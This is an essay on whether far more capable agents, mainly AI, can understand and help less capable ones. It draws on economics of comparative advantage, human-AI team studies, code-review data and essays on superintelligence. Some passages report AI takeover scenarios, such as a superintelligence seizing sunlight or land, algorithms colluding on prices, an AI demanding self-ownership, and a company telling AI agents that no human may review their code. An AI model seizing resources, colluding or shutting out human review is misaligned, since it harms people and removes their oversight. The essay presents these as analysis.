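# Whether a much more capable intelligence can contribute to or understand the projects of much less capable ones

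## What the question asks

The question is whether a much more capable agent can understand what a less capable one is trying to do and contribute to it. It also covers whether the less capable agent can follow the result, or at least tell whether it is any good. The agents may be people, animals, organisations or machines, though much of the recent writing is about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outperform people. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all studied cooperation between agents of very unequal ability, and they disagree about how far it can go.

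The *stronger agent* in a domain is the one that performs better, and the other is the *weaker agent*. The labels can swap when the domain changes. A heart surgeon is the stronger agent in the operating theatre but probably the weaker one on her patient's farm. The *capability gap* is how much better the stronger agent performs. A *project* is an aim that an agent pursues over time, together with the agent's view of what would count as success. A *contribution* is an action that advances a project by the standards of the agent whose project it is, so even excellent work isn't a contribution if it doesn't advance the project by those standards.

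Suppose a village asks a brilliant engineer for help with a footbridge. The villagers want their children to reach school when the river is high, and they want to be able to mend the bridge themselves. The engineer might build a steel bridge that nobody in the village can repair. She might misunderstand the purpose and build a bridge for carts, a mile from the school. She might prefer to work on something else. Or she might give the villagers a sound design that they can't tell from an unsound one, because they can't do the calculations.

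A child who asks an illustrator for help with a drawing of a horse can judge the result more easily, since she can see whether she likes it. The danger is that the illustrator draws a much better horse and the picture is no longer hers. He may also remove a fifth leg that she added to show the horse running.

The case is no longer hypothetical for a mathematician with a conjecture. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026), he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than a traditional proof. Lean is a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every logical step against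 basic axioms. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. A mathematics professor, writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), puts the length at roughly 250,000 pages. Reading that at ten pages a day would take about 68 years.

Such a proof could contain an error that nobody finds, or it could be correct and still miss what the mathematician was after. The professor in CNA holds that mathematics is about understanding why proofs work and extending them to new settings, and he worries that this understanding could vanish once machines supply the proofs. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. A correct proof that no one has read presumably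 already counts for something by Juhász's standard, since it adds to knowledge, but most of the work is still to do by the professor's. The two men disagree about what the project is, and being better at mathematics doesn't settle that for the stronger agent.

### Four separate questions

The bridge, the drawing and the conjecture raise four questions that people often treat as one. Can the stronger agent help? Can it understand the aim? Does it have a reason to help? Can the weaker agent understand or check the help?

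A helper can do good without understanding the aim. A pharmacist who fills a prescription correctly helps a patient whose plans she knows nothing about, because a doctor has already turned the patient's needs into an exact request. The villagers have no one to do this for them, so their engineer has to work out the aim herself.

Understanding an aim also doesn't give anyone a reason to serve it. A good swindler understands his victim's hopes in detail. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker makes the general point in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Pinker means this as reassurance, since it implies that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. But it also implies that such a machine need not want to help with footbridges.

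A weaker agent can benefit from a stronger one's work well before understanding it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim gave the *Financial Times* an example, which is summarised in the Russian-language Mosregtoday article *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI presented a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. Kim said that the proof had simplified his own work and removed some technical difficulties. Nobody had yet verified the proof, so it had helped him only if it is right, and he did not know whether anybody understood it.

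Mathematicians can also use the proof checker Lean to confirm a proof that none of them understands, but the confirmation covers only the code they give it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who reads the paper to understand the result may be studying an argument that no checker has confirmed.

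Evidence about what the stronger agent can do for the weaker one is little help in judging what the weaker one can understand in return. An engineer could understand villagers' wishes perfectly and still produce a design that they have to take on trust.

### Kinds of gap

The difficulty of cooperation also depends on what the stronger agent is better at. Speed is the simplest case. A helper that does a month of work in a day may do nothing its partner couldn't do, but each morning the partner returns to a project far beyond where they left it. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects that a few such days would be overwhelming.

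A doctor knows more than a patient who has never heard of his own disease, and can close some of that gap by telling him about it. Part of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also be a gap in knowledge. Another commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that people have pulled ahead largely by accumulating knowledge over generations, and that a human raised by chimpanzees would have far less influence over the world.

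Reliability matters most in long tasks. Suppose two bookkeepers know the same rules, but one makes an average of one mistake per hundred entries and the other one per million. A client would hardly notice the difference on any single entry. But if the mistakes are independent, the first bookkeeper completes a hundred-entry ledger without error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and the second about 99.99% of the time.

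The weaker agent also lacks some concepts. Villagers who judge a bridge by the thickness of its beams can't ask whether it will resonate under marching feet, because they have no notion of resonance. More facts about this bridge won't help them much. The engineer would have to teach them some physics before they could weigh her warning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised here from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, and it need not be better or faster at the things that people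 can do. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. Bostrom says that the three forms differ in "direct reach" (the tasks each is suited to) but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others.

In principle, a weaker partner with enough time can retrace the steps of a mind that differs only in speed. If the minds differ in quality, the partner may lack a concept that extra time alone doesn't supply. In practice, the partner may never have enough time. Each line of Alpöge's Lean code is a small logical step, but there are too many lines for a human to follow the whole.

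### Why gaps are uneven

Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a collection of separate abilities, each suited to particular goals in particular domains. He adds that anyone who wants to know about the world has to engage with it one domain at a time. The engineer understands loads and spans but doesn't know which bank of the river floods in spring. The villagers do, so until she asks them or watches the river for a year, they may be more capable than she is of choosing where to build.

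The structure of a task matters as well. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would finish only a bit sooner than one. Even the gap between people and chimpanzees has places where it reverses. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, drawing on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, reports that chimpanzees have better working memory than people in some cases. (This is a second-hand report of a contested kind of comparison, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

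AI systems at the end of 2026 are uneven in the same way. In chess, a human who teams up with a program plays worse than the program alone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Parts of mathematics have gone a similar way. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two Millennium Prize problems that people claimed to solve with AI during the year. Mathematicians had previously solved one of the seven. Reliability lags behind. According to CNA, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October and has retracted some of them because of mistakes. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that the models he uses in his research still need considerable supervision. He asks two or three other models to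 find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. It's less clear how well AI systems choose problems. The professor in CNA believes that current models would not have known how to ask the questions behind compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much shorter, but he describes no test of this.

### Three answers

One answer is that greater capability includes the ability to understand and to help. Pinker, who holds a version of this view, thinks it is incoherent to fear that a powerful machine would carry out an instruction literally and wreck everything its owner cared about. He argues that intelligence includes choosing actions that balance conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker means in context. He writes that only in a television comedy does a robot told to "grab the waiter" lift the head waiter over its head. On this view, an engineer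 who builds the village a bridge it can't use is a worse engineer than we thought.

This argument is persuasive about agents who are good at everything. It's weaker if abilities come separately, as Pinker himself believes, because a system could then be superb at structural design and poor at working out what villagers want. Pinker would probably answer that people test a machine before they give it control, and he does say that the frightening scenarios assume designers foolish enough not to. But then safety depends on the designers' care rather than the machine's intelligence. And because Pinker separates intelligence from motivation, his argument doesn't show that an agent that understands a request will act on it.

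Others hold that a large enough gap in intelligence ends cooperation. They usually compare it to the gap between people and ants, though Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, attributes our failure to trade with ants to the lack of a shared language. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that including people would help a superintelligence with almost no problem, and would slow it down in building a power plant or designing an experiment. Doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence wanting varied advice would not need people, because it could design AI minds that are far more diverse and cheaper to run.

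The chess example also shows that a stronger agent can help a weaker one in the same domain where the weaker one has nothing to offer it. A human adds nothing to a chess program's play, but plays a good deal better with the program's help. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly asking whether people would be useful to a superintelligence, which bears on its reasons for keeping them around. Their argument doesn't count against its ability to help people. It also wouldn't apply to an agent that wanted the villagers to succeed at their own project, since no other mind could take the villagers' place. They expect such preferences to be rare, because they think almost any preference one can imagine could be better satisfied by something other than people. The disagreement is then about what the stronger agent wants and how it came to want it.

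A third group starts from a similar point. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that cooperation depends on how designers build a system and won't emerge just from making it more capable. The usual model in machine learning, a Markov decision process, assumes that an agent taking action a in state s arrives in state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a), whatever policy π it follows. They object that people, institutions and other programs adapt to a system once it is in use, so the probabilities become P_π(s′|s,a), which depend on the policy. They give the example of radiologists who work with a diagnostic AI. Junior doctors learn to see the patterns the AI marks, senior doctors get out of practice, and the AI learns from doctors' confirmations of its own suggestions. Each diagnosis may be helpful while the doctors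 gradually lose the ability to notice when one is wrong.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system would struggle to predict all this and allow for it, because no past data exist on how people will respond to a system that nobody has yet deployed, people change their behaviour when they know something is predicting it, and the possible combinations of responses are too many to model. They add that even if the system predicted perfectly, the people affected would still have had no say. They propose, among other things, testing systems against partners who adapt and judging them partly by how they affect human skill and choice.

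Trivedi and colleagues wrote a position paper, and its radiology case is hypothetical, though they also cite observed cases such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society settles on one of several workable arrangements. This is broader than an engineer helping a village, so their argument applies only partly here. The size of the capability gap still matters in their argument, because they expect a more capable system that exploits past regularities to provoke larger and more abrupt reactions than a weak one would. A design flaw that does little harm in a modest assistant could therefore matter a great deal in a very strong one.

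## What there is to gain from working with a less capable agent

Economists have known since David Ricardo's 1817 work on foreign trade that two parties can both gain from an exchange even if one of them is worse at producing everything. Each party only needs a *comparative advantage*, which means that it gives up less of other output than its partner does to produce a particular good. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have little use for people because it could do everything better, but greater ability alone isn't enough to establish this.

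Suppose that in an hour a stronger agent can make 100 bridge designs or carry out 50 inspections, while a weaker agent can make one design or carry out two inspections. Both want designs and inspections. The stronger agent is faster at both jobs, but it gives up two designs for each inspection it carries out, while the weaker agent gives up only half a design. Both are therefore better off if the weaker agent carries out inspections for the stronger one in exchange for designs, at any rate between half a design and two designs per inspection.

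If the agents trade one design for each inspection, the weaker agent can spend an hour on two inspections and exchange them for two designs, instead of the one it would have made alone. The stronger agent spends 72 seconds on the two designs and avoids 144 seconds of inspecting. Both gain, but the trade matters far more to the weaker agent, since the stronger one saves only 72 seconds, or 2% of its hour.

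### The cost of explaining and checking

So far neither agent has spent any time on the exchange itself, but in practice the stronger agent has to say which bridge needs inspecting and what to look for, and then check whether the report is right. The time and effort this takes is the *coordination overhead*. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay about work in a world of strong AI, makes it a main objection to hiring people, arguing that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than a customer would need to explain them to a person.

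In the bridge example, the stronger agent needs 72 seconds to inspect a bridge and 36 seconds to make a design, which it can trade for an inspection by the weaker agent. The trade saves it 36 seconds, so if explaining and checking take longer than that per inspection, it does better to inspect the bridge itself. The weaker agent can accept less in return, but the least that makes sense for it is half a design, which raises the limit only to 54 seconds. If the overhead exceeds 72 seconds, the stronger agent should do the inspection itself even if the weaker agent asks for nothing in return.

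If the stronger agent becomes ten times faster at both jobs, it still gives up two designs for each inspection, so Ricardo's theorem still predicts a gain from trade. But inspecting a bridge now takes it 7.2 seconds and making a design takes 3.6, so the trade ends once the overhead passes 3.6 seconds. For each minute it spends explaining, it used to give up fewer than two designs and now gives up almost seventeen. This wouldn't happen if explaining and checking also became ten times faster, but its partner still listens at the old speed. The stronger agent can avoid some of this loss if it can work on something else while its partner reads the instructions.

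The weaker agent can tolerate far more overhead than the stronger one. It needs an hour to make a design itself but only half an hour of inspecting to get one in exchange, so it still gains if the exchange takes less than 30 extra minutes of its time per design. It should therefore do as much of the coordinating as it can. Villagers who want a footbridge, for example, might spend a week measuring the river and writing down what they need, so that the engineer has to read only one page.

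Long partnerships also help, because one explanation can serve for many jobs. If the stronger agent spends an hour teaching the weaker one to inspect bridges, it recovers that hour after 100 inspections at the original speeds, assuming no other overhead. At the higher speeds it needs 1,000 inspections, which would take the weaker agent 500 hours rather than 50.

### Smith, Yudkowsky and the horses

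In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task. In his main example, an AI with a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 between them.

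The usual reply is that computing power will become so cheap that nobody will need to choose between uses of AI. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for the best uses of AI and so makes it more expensive to divert AI to lesser ones. I think he is right, but by the same reasoning, every second an AI spends explaining a job to a person or checking the result also becomes more expensive. His argument works best for a doctor who can see her patients without taking up any of the AI's time.

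The theorem also leaves out what the weaker agent needs to live on. Suppose its food and land cost the equivalent of 12 designs a day. In eight hours it can make eight designs alone or earn 16 by trading, so it needs trade to survive. If stronger agents bid up the price of land until the weaker agent needs 20 designs a day, it can't survive, even though trade still doubles its income. Something like this happened to horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, the city land under their stables and the time people spent caring for them were worth more in other uses.

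Smith discusses the horses himself. He distinguishes computing power, which people don't need to live, from energy and land, which they do. A shortage of chips limits the amount of AI without hurting people, but a shortage of energy could lead the owners of AI to outbid everyone else for fuel and even food. He expects governments to prevent that. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he added that one can read it as an argument for some limit on data centres.

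Survival is also a low standard. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a forum post, points out that comparative advantage does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Smith cites a formal model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages drop suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

Later in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argued against the hope that superintelligences would leave people alone because the solar system has plenty of room. He calculated that letting sunlight through to Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. Offering him a cookie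 that he values at more than $77 wouldn't be enough either, because he can buy the same cookie for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem and works through it with two imaginary countries that trade hot dogs for buns. By trading, the more productive country saves one hour of labour in 26, and the other saves five in 50. He objects that the calculation assumes both countries go on existing. A superintelligence could keep the sunlight for itself, and he thinks it would be odd if people could turn $77 of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce with the same sunlight.

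The theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, so the stronger agent might do even better by taking what the weaker one has. In the bridge example, the stronger agent saves 72 seconds for each hour the weaker one works. If it could easily seize the weaker agent's workshop and save two minutes an hour by using it, it would gain less by trading. Yudkowsky's historical case is the European settlement of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than the labour of the people living on it. Europeans also traded extensively with Native Americans, in furs and deerskins among other things, but this trade didn't protect Native Americans' land.

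A stronger agent also has less need to hire anyone if it can easily run a copy of itself. The copy could do the inspections while the original makes designs. Smith would say that the copy uses computing power that has better uses, so the need to hire again depends on how scarce computing power is.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post responding to Yudkowsky, treats the fate of horses as a question about economics and only marginally about AI. The horses also owned nothing, whereas people who own land or shares in AI companies could live on the income even if nobody wanted their labour. Smith assumes that people will own the AI, though one of his worries is that it might demand ownership of itself.

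I think Smith and Yudkowsky disagree less about economics than about who will be able to enforce the rules. Smith writes about AI systems that have human owners, under governments that can restrain those owners. Yudkowsky writes about superintelligences that don't care about people and that nobody can restrain. Comparative advantage gives us a good reason to expect some paid human work in Smith's world, provided the overhead is low, but it offers no protection in Yudkowsky's.

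### Ants and honeyguides

Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, and tries to show that the trade would be worthwhile if we could.

Grace first estimates what ants would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million ants needs 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that $5 would draw them away from foraging. In return, they could clean a cafeteria. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass, and if it strips a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams. A human cleaner in America costs around $35 an hour.

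These are rough guesses, and an ant colony that can strip a carcass may not be able to sweep a floor. But Grace thinks sweeping is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to cracks in them, or check a wall for smoke. We can't get most of this work by force, since killing a colony gets us only its dirt and a few crumbs.

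Grace accepts that ants may lack more than language. They may also lack the concepts needed to trade with us, or the memory and stable identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. But some trades would need very little of this. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that we'll put honey in the garden if they leave and put out poison if they stay, both sides would be better off than they are now. For the same reason, she doubts that people would need to understand most of a superintelligence's concepts to trade with it.

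A field experiment with a wild bird, the greater honeyguide, supports the idea that a very simple signal can be enough. The honeyguide eats beeswax and lives in much of sub-Saharan Africa. It leads people to wild bees' nests by calling and flying from tree to tree. The people subdue the bees with smoke, chop the nest open, take the honey and leave the wax. *Guides and cheats*, another study of this partnership, reports that honeyguides have extremely limited access to beeswax without human help.

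Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique use a special call, a loud trill followed by a short grunt, which they believe attracts honeyguides. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether it does. According to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016), they played recordings of the traditional call on some experimental honey-hunting trips, and on others played arbitrary words shouted by honey-hunters or the calls of another bird.

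Compared with control sounds, the traditional call raised the chance that a honeyguide would guide the party from about 33% to 66%, and the overall chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%. Dividing the chance of finding a nest by the chance of being guided suggests that about half of the guided searches succeeded with the control sounds, and about four-fifths with the traditional call. So the call may have improved the partnership after the bird began guiding, as well as making it more likely to begin.

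The honeyguide doesn't need to understand why people want honey, and the people don't have to promise it anything. They have no use for the wax, so they lose nothing by leaving it for the bird. Even in this simple arrangement, the wax doesn't always go to the bird that guided them. *Guides and cheats* describes other honeyguides that arrive after the people have left and eat wax they did nothing to find.

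Honeyguides and people each do something that the other does badly. So do people and Grace's ants, which can get into places that we can't. This might not be true of people and a much more capable AI. Grace thinks people will eventually have less to offer AI systems than ants would have to offer us if we could talk to them. But she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and points out that even an unskilled creature can be worth dealing with if it moves out of the way when asked.

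I don't find that last point very reassuring. The ants gain from moving out of the way only because we would otherwise kill them, and we gain only if killing them is more trouble than asking them to move. So a shared language lets a weak agent trade whatever it has to offer, but it may have nothing to offer except getting out of the way.

### Weak links

The bridge inspections were separate jobs, so a bad one did no harm to the others. In many projects, though, one failed step can spoil the rest. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, covers projects in which every step has to succeed. In the simplest version, step *i* succeeds with probability qᵢ and failures are independent, so the project's chance of success is the product q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

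A task of ten steps, each with a reliability of 0.99, has a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 chance of success. If a weaker partner takes over one step and performs it with a reliability of 0.7, the chance of success falls by 0.265, to 0.99⁹ × 0.7 ≈ 0.639. The same partner lowers it much less if the other nine steps have a reliability of only 0.90. The chance of success then falls by 0.077, from about 0.349 with all ten steps at 0.90.

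Part of the difference arises because 0.7 is further below 0.99 than below 0.90. But the same drop also matters more when the other steps are more reliable. Reducing one step's reliability from 0.90 to 0.7 lowers the chance of overall success by 0.077 when the other nine steps have a reliability of 0.90, and by 0.183 when they have a reliability of 0.99. The loss is the drop in reliability multiplied by the product of all the other reliabilities. A careless inspector therefore does more damage on a bridge that everyone else has built well, where her mistake wastes all their work, than on one that would probably have collapsed anyway.

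This limits how far a weak partner can compensate by accepting lower pay. If a finished bridge is worth $1 million, replacing one of ten excellent partners with the weak one lowers the project's expected value by about $265,000. Someone who would have earned $100,000 for the job couldn't make up the difference even by working for free. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* similarly argues that few patients would choose a human surgeon, however cheap, if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate.

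Checking the weak step can recover most of the loss. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten of the weak partner's failures in time to fix them. The reliability of that step rises from 0.70 to 0.97, and the chance that the project succeeds rises from 0.639 to 0.886. But if checking the step takes the stronger agent as long as doing it, the stronger agent might as well do the step itself.

The O-ring model also implies that a stronger agent may help weaker ones only slightly by taking over one step of their project. Suppose the villagers' bridge needs ten steps and they have a 0.90 chance of getting each one right. If a perfect engineer takes over one step, their chance of success rises only from 0.349 to 0.387. To make a large difference, she has to take over several steps or help the villagers perform theirs better.

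### How mixed teams perform

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (both figures are Hedges' g, which includes a correction for small samples).

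The results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both of them, with a gain of 0.46 over the people. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. Experiments by one research group, which used the same AI accuracy and the same interface for several tasks, show both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
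| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for overruling an AI that is better at it.

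These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system that automatically updates the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the human checks were limited, so individual figures may contain mistakes. But the overall pattern held despite changes in both the technology and the method.

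This is good evidence that a stronger agent can help a weaker one, at least on tasks short enough to test in an experiment. It's weaker evidence that the weaker agent is useless to the stronger one. Most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis had the person and the AI each make the complete decision rather than specialise. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the labour was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better partner alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. The experiments also measure performance without counting the AI's time, so they don't test Smith's argument, in which the AI is needed elsewhere.

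People may also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Teams did better in the studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. When the AI explained its advice, teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone if people also received feedback, and to do worse if they didn't. This may be because people need to see how an AI's advice turns out before they can tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one.

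### When the person should step aside

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why a team might do worse than one of its members. A person has information H about an unknown fact, such as whether a patient is ill, and receives a signal A from an AI. The most that a perfect reasoner who already had H could gain from the signal is v(A|H). The person's actual benefit is v(A|H) minus a penalty for using the signal badly. If the penalty is larger than v(A|H), the person would have done better without the AI.

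The benefit can be large when the two have different evidence. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one examines a patient and flags the disease, there is a 6.5% chance that the patient has it. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

But if the doctor and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, their agreement means much less. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap with a coefficient, λ, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They assume that people ignore the overlap and treat the AI as an independent source, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

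A similar small calculation shows what goes wrong. A doctor averages four readings of a patient's blood pressure, each with an error variance of 1, and her average has an error variance of 0.25. A program then gives her the average of two readings, and she combines the two averages as if they came from six separate readings.

If the program's two readings were both among her own four, she has counted them twice. Her error variance rises to 10/36, or about 0.28, so she would have been better off ignoring the program. If one of the two was new to her, her error variance falls to 8/36, or about 0.22, which is better than she or the program could do alone. If the program instead has 20 readings, including all four of hers, its average has an error variance of 0.05. Mixing in her own readings again raises this to about 0.056, so the patient would be better off if she just used the program's answer.

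Amin and colleagues find the same three outcomes in their model as the AI improves. With low overlap, the person and AI together do best at first, and later the AI alone does best. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, a better one makes the combination best, and eventually the AI alone does best. With high overlap, the combination is never best, and the best option changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone. A perfect reasoner would always benefit from the AI's signal, because she would discount the part she already knew.

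They conclude that the AI must eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. I'd add an exception for cases where the person's evidence and the AI's don't overlap at all. It's then correct to treat them as independent, and the person always has something to add. A villager who knows which bank of the river floods is in this position as long as the engineer has no other way to find out. The model also covers only decisions with a right answer that both parties are trying to reach, so we can't infer from it when the villagers should give up deciding what the bridge is for.

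### Review at a software company

The clearest measurements of coordination overhead come from software, where AI now writes a great deal of code that people are supposed to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

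At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI, kept rising with use, and doubled only after roughly nine months. This might be because developers were learning how to work with the tools, which would reduce the overhead of using them. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and better models came out during the same period, so it's unclear exactly how much of the gain AI caused.

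By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. This is close to the arrangement in the bridge example, where the stronger agent designs and the weaker one inspects, but the human inspectors couldn't keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more of the changes than people were. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

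AI-written code may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Using AI to review code doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review found it no easier to keep up than others did. It also describes a company, StrongDM, that has given up on human review and instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

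He and colleagues found that developers reversed or fixed merged changes about as often as before. So there was much less human review without any visible rise in these kinds of failure. The automated reviewers may have been catching the faults that people used to catch. The harm may also take longer than a few months to appear, especially if it comes from developers no longer understanding the code they are responsible for.

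## Dividing work among peers, copies and purpose-built assistants

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated tools took over much of the reviewing from people. A stronger agent that needs help may likewise turn to another strong agent, and the weaker agent then has to compete even for jobs it does well.

Suppose the village's engineer is a computer program with more bridges to design than it can manage. It could work with a *peer*, such as a program that another firm has trained on different bridges. It could start a *copy* of itself, a second running instance with the same abilities and dispositions. It could train a *purpose-built assistant*, perhaps a small program that only checks bolts, or it could ask the villagers for help.

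These partners differ greatly in how long they take to produce. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. Training a new model for a particular purpose would take longer than copying, but far less time than training a person. The villagers already exist, so the engineer only has to coordinate with them.

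| Partner | Cost of making it | Shared context | Shared aims | Shared mistakes | New information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer with a different mind | High, unless one already exists | Some | Has its own | Fewer | A lot |
| Copy | Very low | Everything up to the moment of copying | The same at first | Almost all | None at first |
| Purpose-built assistant | Moderate | Whatever its maker gives it | Its maker's choice, if the training works | Some, especially if it learned from its maker | Little outside its task |
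| Much weaker agent | None, but a lot of explaining | Little | Has its own | Few, though it makes many others | Local knowledge |

Compared with a peer or a purpose-built assistant, a copy seems to need the fewest resources and to share the most context and aims with the stronger agent. But it also seems the most likely to repeat that agent's mistakes and the least likely to add new information. Whether a stronger agent would work mostly with copies therefore depends on how much it values saving resources and trusting its helpers compared with getting a second opinion.

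### Clans of copies

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in unusual detail what an economy of copies might look like. He imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The resulting "em" has the same mental habits as the person scanned. Anyone with spare hardware can copy it, so a firm can train one em for a job and then make as many trained workers as it wants.

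Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. A clan would borrow money, bargain with employers and accept legal liability as a unit. "Spurs" would do most of the work. These are copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by the time it is over. A spur would cost a half or a third as much as a longer-lived worker, but the clan would lose whatever it might have learned from the task.

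Copies could also help when one em knows something that it can't reveal to another. Each em puts a copy of itself, a spur, into a closed "safe", where one spur explains the secret to the other. Only a single yes or no comes out, so the em that doesn't know the secret learns only whether a judge that shares its aims and standards found the case convincing. This only works if the two ems differ in what they know, because a copy couldn't follow an argument that its original couldn't.

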